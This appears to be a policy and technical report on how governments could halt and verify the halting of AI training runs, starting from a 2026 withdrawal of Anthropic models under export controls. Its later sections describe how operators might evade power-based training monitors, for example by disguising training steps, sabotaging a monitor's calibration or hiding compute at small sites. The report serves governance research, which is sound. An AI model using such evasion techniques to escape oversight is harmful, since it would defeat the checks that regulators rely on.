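| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
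| 12 June, evening | Anthropic announces that it is withdrawing both models from all customers |
| Late June | The government lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Customers start to regain access to Fable 5 |

The letter barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling the models for everyone, including Americans, presumably because it had no reliable way to tell its customers' nationalities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls that can establish a customer's nationality.

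A compute provider could face the same problem. If an order barred engineers of one nationality from a training project with staff from several countries, the provider would have to identify which jobs, accounts and automated restarts belonged to the barred engineers. If it couldn't do this in time, it would have to stop the whole project, which would also cut off people the order didn't cover.

The letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration of the technique and replied that it had turned up only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, one official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its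 own security, possibly within weeks.

The government ended the restrictions in stages. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick first cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners". The full release came after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. A second letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), stated that exporting the models no longer required a licence. Legally, the government had imposed a new licence requirement on a product already in use rather than revoked an existing licence, but the effect was the same as an order to stop.

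Few critics argued against the government having this power at all. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Transformer called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold, and noted that the administration's existing feud with Anthropic made its motives hard to judge. MeriTalk quotes Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, who similarly wants such decisions protected from "impulse and political favoritism".

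Their objection has to be weighed against the need for speed. A hearing with published evidence might have taken weeks, and if the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, attackers could have used it during that time. One answer is to act first and require a prompt review afterwards. As far as Anthropic's account shows, the June letter set no end date or review date.

The order made no exception for allies, so businesses and public bodies in friendly countries also lost the models. Their governments had no part in the decision and could not reverse it. A country that rents American compute, or buys chips that need an American licence, would depend on the US government in the same way. An ally that fears a sudden cut-off may look for other suppliers.

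The case gives a rough idea of how much time the legal steps add. The letter arrived 4 hours and 21 minutes after the first contact. If an official phoned the noon job's provider at 12:00 and the provider waited just as long for a letter before acting, the job would still be running at 4:21 pm. By then it would have completed 783 more steps, used 43,500 accelerator-hours and saved four more checkpoints. The technical delay of 21 or 51 minutes calculated earlier would be a small part of the total.

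A finished model is also easier to cut off than a training job, because the company only has to refuse its customers' next requests.

### What pending laws would allow

Congress is considering three major proposals to regulate the most capable AI models. According to a December 2026 article, *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in when the government could step in.

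The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, but it would not restrict training. A developer that failed to get approval could still keep the trained model on its own servers, where its staff could use it or someone could steal it.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so to stop a training run, the regulator would presumably have to show that the particular model was dangerous. A half-trained model may not have been tested yet. If the law counted a checkpoint (a copy saved during training) as a model, the regulator could act on it while training continued. Otherwise it would have to wait for the finished model.

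The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would intervene most directly in developers' work by placing government evaluators inside AI companies and allowing the government to limit how fast capabilities grow. An evaluator who saw a checkpoint's test results on the day they came out could alert the regulator long before the model's release. But most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it passed, or around July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027.

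A November 2026 proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addresses training more directly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* would give the government power to block risky training and would put evaluators inside AI companies. It also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause. The wait would not stop the noon job, but it could delay the second job in the queue if the developer planned to use the first job's model to write code or produce training data for it.

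A power to "block" training could mean refusing permission before a run starts or halting a run already under way. A law meant to halt runs would need to specify who receives the order, how many minutes or hours they have to comply, and whether the job may save its state. Without those details, a provider could reasonably claim to be complying while the job ran for another day.

The main powers in the European Union's AI Act concern the market. Under Article 93, which has been enforceable since August 2026, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act generally does not apply to research and development before a model goes on the market, and it contains no express power to halt a training run. Banning a model from the European market would make it less profitable, which might persuade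 a company to stop training it, but a ban would not deter a developer that planned to use the model only in-house.

The Act does help the Commission learn about large runs. Developers must notify it within two weeks of a model's training reaching 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or of knowing that it will. If each of the noon job's accelerators sustained 400 trillion operations a second, the job would take about 29 days to reach that threshold. A developer that planned the whole run in advance would know much earlier and should notify the Commission then. A developer that waited for the threshold could be six weeks into the run, and possibly finished, before the notice was due.

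Some campaigners, including the group PauseAI, want a global "pause button" that would let governments stop large training runs everywhere. No treaty provides for one. An international body would have to notify its member states, and each would need a law allowing it to order providers to withdraw access. A global pause would not be complete until the slowest country with enough chips for a large training run had acted. If nine countries could halt a run in a day and a tenth took 90 days, developers who expected a pause would have good reason to train in the tenth.

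### Moving to another provider or country

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that as the United States tightened its controls on exports to China, demand for advanced chips rose in neighbouring countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers, partly because Chinese companies could rent the chips there. In response, the November rule adds a licence requirement for chips sent to those four countries and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies.

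A developer that loses its cluster can move its work much faster than it can move machines. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, it could copy the noon job's 11:30 checkpoint to another country in just over three hours, well before most legal deadlines. Finding another 10,000 available accelerators would take longer, unless the developer had reserved them in advance.

An order to one provider does not automatically bind another. The November rule addresses this by applying to American technology in data centres anywhere in the world, whoever owns them. It also counts the computing power of linked data centres together, so a provider cannot avoid the threshold by spreading one customer's work across connected sites. It does not cover a data centre built entirely from Chinese chips.

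A developer could also rent just under 750 H100s at a single site without triggering the rule. Together these chips have about 60 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the trillion-parameter model's training state. Training would be roughly 13 times slower than on the original cluster, so a week's work would take about three months. The developer might try to speed this up by renting from several unconnected providers, but ordinary links between sites would slow a conventional job badly.

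Customer checks may miss a developer that lost its permission for reasons other than its ownership. Under the November rule, data centres check whether customers have owners or parent companies in restricted countries, so an American or European developer whose model had failed a safety test would pass. To stop that developer from resuming training with another provider, the government would need to give other providers the developer's name, much as it does for companies on the Entity List, and ask them to look for accounts opened through intermediaries.

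Governments can also pressure the countries that host the training. In the November rule, the United States warns that it may restrict imports from, or chip exports to, countries that tolerate evasion. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. The disclosures would help Malaysia find a large cluster, but would not show what the cluster's customers are training.

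A government could also restrict the checkpoint itself, but the United States has recently loosened its rules on this. A January 2025 regulation would have required licences to export the weights of some advanced models, but the government never enforced it, and the November rule removed the control on weights. The June letter shows that the Commerce Department can still require licences for particular models, but it has to know about a model before someone copies it abroad.

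### Deleting checkpoints and models

Stopping a training run leaves its checkpoints in storage, and a power to stop training does not necessarily include a power to order their deletion. The best American precedents for ordering deletion come from consumer protection law.

In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law, settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The commission alleged that the company had misled users about its use of face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' face data. The company had 90 days to destroy the models and had to confirm in a sworn statement that it had done so.

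The commission reached a similar settlement in 2022 with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected children's data without parental consent. In 2023 it made the pharmacy chain Rite Aid delete face-recognition images along with the models built from them, and tell third parties that had received them to do the same.

These cases show that a US authority can make a company destroy a trained model, even one built only partly from data the company had no right to use. The rationale is that the company should not keep the benefit of that data. All of the cases were settled, so they are weak evidence of what a court would impose on a company that contested the claims.

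The same reasoning could extend to compute that a developer had no right to use. Suppose the noon job continues after the revocation and saves a checkpoint at 12:30. Half of the last hour's training was unauthorised, so a regulator could argue that the developer must delete that checkpoint and any model later trained from it. This argument would not cover the 11:30 checkpoint, which the developer made with valid permission.

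If the permission ended because of an unpaid bill or a change in trade policy, it seems fair to let the developer keep the 11:30 checkpoint. If tests of that checkpoint revealed a dangerous capability, it is the file the government most needs to control. The consumer cases are little help here, since nobody obtained the data or the compute unlawfully. A law on dangerous training would have to provide for deletion explicitly and cover the smaller 2-byte copies, which are enough to run the model, as well as any copies held by cloud providers and partners.

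Deletion cannot be undone. The government withdrew its June order after 18 days, but if that order had required Anthropic to destroy Fable 5, the company would have had nothing to restore on 1 July. Deletion would also destroy evidence that a court or regulator might need. An order could instead first require the developer to seal the checkpoints, for example by encrypting them and giving the key to a court, and allow deletion only after a review. The sealed copy would be a target for thieves in the meantime, so a government might still accept the risk of a mistake and order immediate deletion of the most dangerous models.

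## Evidence that the work has stopped

The Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum to swear that it had destroyed its models. A compute provider could make a similar statement after halting a training job, but it would be only as reliable as the provider's knowledge and honesty. An honest provider may not know that a remote service is still running for the developer, so it needs records from every system involved. If the provider might be lying, outsiders need evidence it can't fake, such as readings from their own equipment.

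### Quiescence

Zhu and Wang call a withdrawn authorisation quiescent when no further action can take effect under it and the records account for any action that took effect before the fences were in place. An honest operator would have to show that both conditions hold.

Quiescence is different from idleness, because the accelerators may be busy with another customer's work after the developer's authorisation has become quiescent. An authorisation can also fail to be quiescent after every process has exited, if a timer is set to start a new job at midnight. Quiescence doesn't undo earlier work, so a checkpoint saved before the fence was in place stays in storage, and removing it is a separate task.

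Quiescence implies that a training job has stopped only if the cluster requires permission for continued computation as well as for launch, for example at every training step. In Zhu and Wang's definition, an action takes effect once it needs no further permission. If a cluster checks permission only at launch, the noon job took effect when it launched, and its authorisation could count as quiescent while all 10,000 accelerators kept training.

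### From revocation to certificate

Zhu and Wang's protocol produces a signed certificate of quiescence. Applied to the noon example, it would work as follows:

1. **Retire the epoch.** At noon, the issuer records that epoch 41 has ended. In the same operation, it fixes the list of systems that could act under epoch 41 and the list of messages still in transit between them.
2. **Stop new grants.** The issuer refuses to create, pass on or extend any permission under epoch 41.
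3. **Install the fences.** The scheduler, the checkpoint storage and every other resource on the list start refusing requests under epoch 41.
4. **Account for the messages.** Each message in transit at noon must end up accepted, refused or expired.
5. **Combine the reports.** Each system signs a report on its fence, its remaining work and its messages. A separate program checks the reports and issues the certificate if they are complete and consistent.

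The fences do not all have to be installed at the same time. Each resource keeps its own ordered log, which shows whether a request came before or after that resource's fence. If the storage system installed its fence at 12:35, it would already have accepted the 12:30 checkpoint and would then issue a receipt for it. The certificate could still be valid, but the protocol would have recorded half an hour of unauthorised training without preventing it.

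Messages in transit need a separate check because two accurate reports can both miss them. Suppose the job asked another service at 11:59 to copy the 11:30 checkpoint to a different site. The cluster reports that it has nothing left to send, and the copying service reports that it has nothing to do because it has not yet received the request. The copy can still go ahead once the request arrives.

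The protocol gives every message its own identifier and matches the record of its sending with a record of what happened to it. Comparing totals would not be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out. If the copying service accepted the request before its fence took effect, the service would also have to account for the copying that followed.

### A worker with two authorisations

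Suppose the developer and a university can each authorise a program that tests AI models. The developer withdraws its authorisation while the program is partway through a test that relies on it. The university's authorisation is still valid, so the program has to stop relying on the developer's without shutting down.

Zhu and Wang's solution is to record every combination of authorisations that would be enough for a task, and which combination the task is using. If authorisation A or B alone would be enough for a test, the system can switch the test from A to B in one indivisible operation. It must first confirm that B is current and make a fresh decision that B permits the test. Nothing else about the test can change, so the developer can't use the switch to start something new. Until the switch, the test depends on A, even though B would have allowed it.

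A test of the developer's unreleased model on the university's machines might need both authorisations. If so, the test has to end when A is withdrawn, but the program can continue the university's other work.

### Three verdicts

The program that checks the reports can reach one of three verdicts:

- **Quiescent:** the reports are complete and show that nothing can take effect under the old authorisation.
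- **Not quiescent:** the reports show a specific problem, such as a live task or a message that nobody has accounted for.
- **Indeterminate:** the reports show no specific problem, but some evidence is missing or contradictory.

Waiting is never enough to change either of the other verdicts to "quiescent". If the storage system does not answer, it may have crashed or lost its connection, or it may be busy saving the developer's next checkpoint, and an hour of silence does not rule out any of these. An expired lease is better evidence, because the resource itself rejects work after the expiry time. Zhu and Wang accept expiry as evidence if the clocks are trustworthy and the lease covers all the work that it led to, directly or indirectly.

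A remote service that can neither list its remaining work nor install a fence may look the same from outside whether or not it is about to act. One such service could block the certificate indefinitely, so the operator would have to isolate it or find other evidence.

### What Zhu and Wang tested

Zhu and Wang built a small version of the system and tested it in 17 scenarios. In the main scenarios, a worker program scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted the action anyway.

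| Steps taken besides cancellation | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Epoch retired, no fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Epoch retired and fence installed | 2 | Refused in both |
| Same, after restarting from saved records | 1 | Refused |
| Same, with a process that had loaded old records | 1 | Refused |

All 17 scenarios ended as expected. The same people wrote the scenarios and the expected results, so this shows that the program follows its design but doesn't measure how often real systems fail. The comparison in the table is more informative. The worker behaved the same way each time, so it was the fence that stopped the late action.

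A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. Zhu and Wang then altered the records in 44 ways, for example by changing a message's sending time to one after the revocation, and recalculated the digital fingerprints so that the files looked intact. The checker rejected all 44.

The system ran locally, and the actions were harmless entries in a log. Zhu and Wang did not test a remote service or a training cluster.

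The paper also proves that the protocol never issues a false certificate if the list of systems is complete, every controlled action passes through a fence, and nobody forges reports or rolls back the records. A complete list may be the hardest of these conditions to meet on a cluster, where one forgotten timer or direct login would invalidate the result. An operator who wants to hide work can also leave a system off the list.

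### Checking a complete shutdown

Outside checks are easiest when the order requires the whole data centre to shut down. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort for known sites, because an operator can cut the power to every chip in a building from one point. Inspectors then only have to confirm that the chips are off and stay off, without working out what the chips are computing.

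Inspectors could start at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes visits in which inspectors count the chips and set up cameras to make sure that none are removed. The delay depends mainly on how quickly the inspectors can get in. At one minute per server, one person would need almost 21 hours to check the noon job's 1,250 servers, and a team of ten would need about two hours. The cameras would have to keep running after the team left, because the operator could restart the servers.

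A power meter that the inspectors control would show the halt within seconds, because power use would fall by most of the noon job's 14 megawatts. Small amounts of hidden work would be harder to rule out. If the inspectors could not attribute 140 kilowatts to lighting, cooling and other equipment, that would be enough power to run 100 accelerators.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derive a general limit on the computation an operator could hide from an energy meter. As a share of what the machine could do in the same period, it is at most

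h·(r₁ − r₀)/q + U/(q·C)

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity used by declared work, and C is that capacity in operations. Each declared operation uses between r₀ and r₁ units of energy, and each hidden operation uses at least q. U is the uncertainty about the energy used for everything else, such as cooling and idle chips.

The first term exists because an operator can do the declared work efficiently and use the compute this saves for hidden work. After a complete shutdown, there is no declared work, so h is zero and only the second term remains. Switching the servers off instead of leaving them idle should reduce the second term too.

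### When other work may continue

A government might stop a developer's training but let the company keep running its models for customers. The data centre would still draw power, so inspectors would have to distinguish the permitted work from training.

Total energy use is a weak test in this case. Kimpson and colleagues calculate from measurements on Nvidia A100 GPUs that an operator could, in the worst case, hide work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs faster. That worst case may not be achievable, but a schedule they constructed hid at least 0.41 times the capacity. If inspectors could impose every extra restriction in the analysis, including re-running the declared work themselves, the limit would fall to 0.059. On the noon cluster, that still equals 590 accelerators.

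The pattern of a chip's power use over time reveals more about its work than the total does. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. Their software distinguished training, the use of trained models and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power during each step, when the optimiser updates the model.

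Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training. Their detector caught three of them at least 99% of the time. The fourth mixed ordinary use of a model with small updates to a few added parameters, and the detector caught it only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

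Inspectors can teach software to recognise permitted work and report anything else, rather than teach it to recognise training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 GPU, with idling and answering users as the permitted work. The software caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among users' requests, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

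That is a good result for a single chip. But if 10,000 accelerators each raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive one about every three seconds. They would have to combine the readings or accept slower detection. One alarm is also too few to estimate the rate accurately.

The operator could also sabotage the monitor before the halt. The monitor learns from recordings made on the operator's own chips, and the operator might train a model while inspectors are making them. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold was enough to stop the monitor from detecting one kind of hidden training. The monitor showed no sign of the problem and still detected undisguised training, so a simple test would not have exposed the sabotage. To prevent this, inspectors would need to control the software on the chips while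 making the recordings.

### One meter for the whole building

Probes on every accelerator would be expensive and intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether a single meter for the building could replace them. In each training step, chips draw more power while they calculate and less while they exchange results. The paper's software looks for this cycle in the power readings and tracks it if it speeds up or slows down.

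In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings. The meter has to take at least two readings a second. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, a fully compliant data centre would still set off about three alarms a day, so inspectors would need to look at many windows together.

The best disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step. It hid training in up to 73% of the windows, but a test that combined the windows detected 44% of these runs within an hour and 87% within a day. In a small experiment, the disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result. A developer who needed only a few more hours of training might accept the extra computation and the risk of detection.

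The simulated runs performed between 0.5 and 1.5 steps a second, and the software searched for rhythms near that range. The noon job takes 20 seconds per step, which is far too slow for that search to detect. Kimpson and colleagues say that inspectors could search for slower rhythms by analysing longer stretches of readings. This would presumably delay detection.

Other equipment can produce a similar rhythm in a building's power use, so an alarm is a reason to investigate rather than proof of training. An operator could also install batteries that smooth out the power use, perhaps for an innocent reason such as protecting the grid. Inspectors would then need another meter between the batteries and the chips.

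### Network traffic, attestation and approval

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes devices that intercept traffic between servers and compare it with the declared work. After a complete halt, the traffic should stop within one training step, which is 20 seconds for the noon job. The devices would miss a small model being trained on the eight accelerators inside one server.

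*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway, still at the design stage, that would record a timestamped fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. If asked later, the operator would have to show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. The fingerprints would help with an investigation after a halt, but they would not raise an immediate alarm.

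Inspectors could also limit the traffic so that large training runs become impractical. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry text to and from users but not the results that chips exchange during training. The noon job would take about 78 times as long on one such group, so a week's training would take a year and a half.

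Baker and colleagues consider attestation by the chips potentially the most precise method, but it requires chips that neither the operator nor a hostile manufacturer has tampered with. Ansari writes that the secure features on current accelerators are better suited to checking single chips than to proving something about a whole training run. After a shutdown, attestation also can't distinguish a chip that is switched off from one that the operator has disconnected and put to work, because neither sends reports. Zhu and Wang's checker would classify both cases as indeterminate.

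Under another proposal, no large training run could start until several governments had signed an approval. After a halt order, they would refuse to sign, which would immediately block the developer from starting another run. But a run that was already approved could continue unless its approval expired. Enforcement would also depend on chips or software that block runs without a signed approval, so an approval system alone cannot show that nothing is running.

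Inspectors can check afterwards whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' time. Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running parts of that work on a computer that both sides trust. If inspectors could account for 95% of the time on the noon cluster's 10,000 accelerators, the other 5% would come to 12,000 accelerator-hours a day, equivalent to 500 accelerators running around the clock.

### Undeclared chips and scattered training

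All these checks depend on inspectors knowing where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can still reveal most data centres with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100 chips, mainly because of their cooling equipment. Below that size, detection becomes much harder:

| Size in H100 equivalents | Power | What an observer might see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Unusually large cooling equipment for the size of the building |
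| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

A cluster the size of the noon job is therefore close to the limit of detection, even if nobody tries to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents cannot be ruled out. They cite Epoch AI's estimate that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips have a known owner. They expect that researchers could trace many of the rest, but about a million would remain unaccounted for, enough for 100 jobs like the one at noon.

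Hidden sites can be useful to a developer even if they are too small for a large training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that a developer could do forbidden research on a small secret cluster and then use the results to train on a large, monitored one. During a halt, the developer could keep improving its methods and be ready when training resumed.

A developer could also spread one training run over many sites. If the noon job were split equally among ten sites, it would draw only 1.4 megawatts at each. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. The noon job's model is 100 times larger, so their results do not show that the developer could move it easily.

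If a developer spread the training across many sites, a power probe on an accelerator could still recognise it, but inspectors would have more sites to visit and would need probes at every one, including sites that might be too small for the rules to cover. Limits on traffic between sites would become less useful as developers found ways to train with less communication. Confirming that training had stopped at one site would not show that it had stopped at the others.

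Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Baker and colleagues add national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which could uncover a hidden site without any monitoring equipment installed there. However, no one can predict how long these methods would take to find a site, and smaller sites employ fewer people who might report them.

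### How ready the methods are

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rated the technology needed to halt AI development. "High" means that no technical obstacle remains, "medium" that practical use would take significant effort, and "low" that not even a working prototype exists. Ansari rated a similar set of methods in April 2026. The categories in the two papers do not match exactly, but the closest equivalents are:

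| Method | Barnett and colleagues, July 2025 | Ansari, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | High | Deployable now |
| Monitoring or restricting work at the data centre | High | Power meters deployable for rough detection |
| Moving chips into declared data centres | Medium | No direct equivalent |
| Tracking location through the chip | Low | Software version near-term, tamper-resistant version needs research |
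| Monitoring or restricting work through the chip | Low | Needs research |
| Monitoring or restricting work through software | Low | Deployable with cooperative operators, near-term against evasion |
| Joint approval of each training run | Not rated | Speculative |

The agreement between the papers is weaker evidence than independent ratings would be, because Ansari cites Barnett and colleagues for some of the ratings. The "high" rating for work at the data centre also covers both simple measures, such as switching chips off, and the much harder task of recognising training from outside.

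Experiments have since made recognising training look more feasible. In April, Ansari noted that nobody had published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Between September and November, Gargiulo, Kulp, Kimpson and their colleagues published some. But the measurements came from a single H200, and the results for a whole building came from simulations. A "high" rating is justified for confirming that a known data centre has shut down, but it is premature for detecting hidden training in one that is still operating.

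The "low" rating for software monitoring now looks too pessimistic for cooperative operators, since Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service already works at scale. But the service relies on software that the customer installs, so it does not work against an operator who wants to cheat.

The published work gives less reason to raise the ratings for controls built into chips, which still lacked working prototypes in April. Ansari found no working prototype for joint approval of training runs either. Nobody has settled who would hold the keys or what should happen if one government does not respond.
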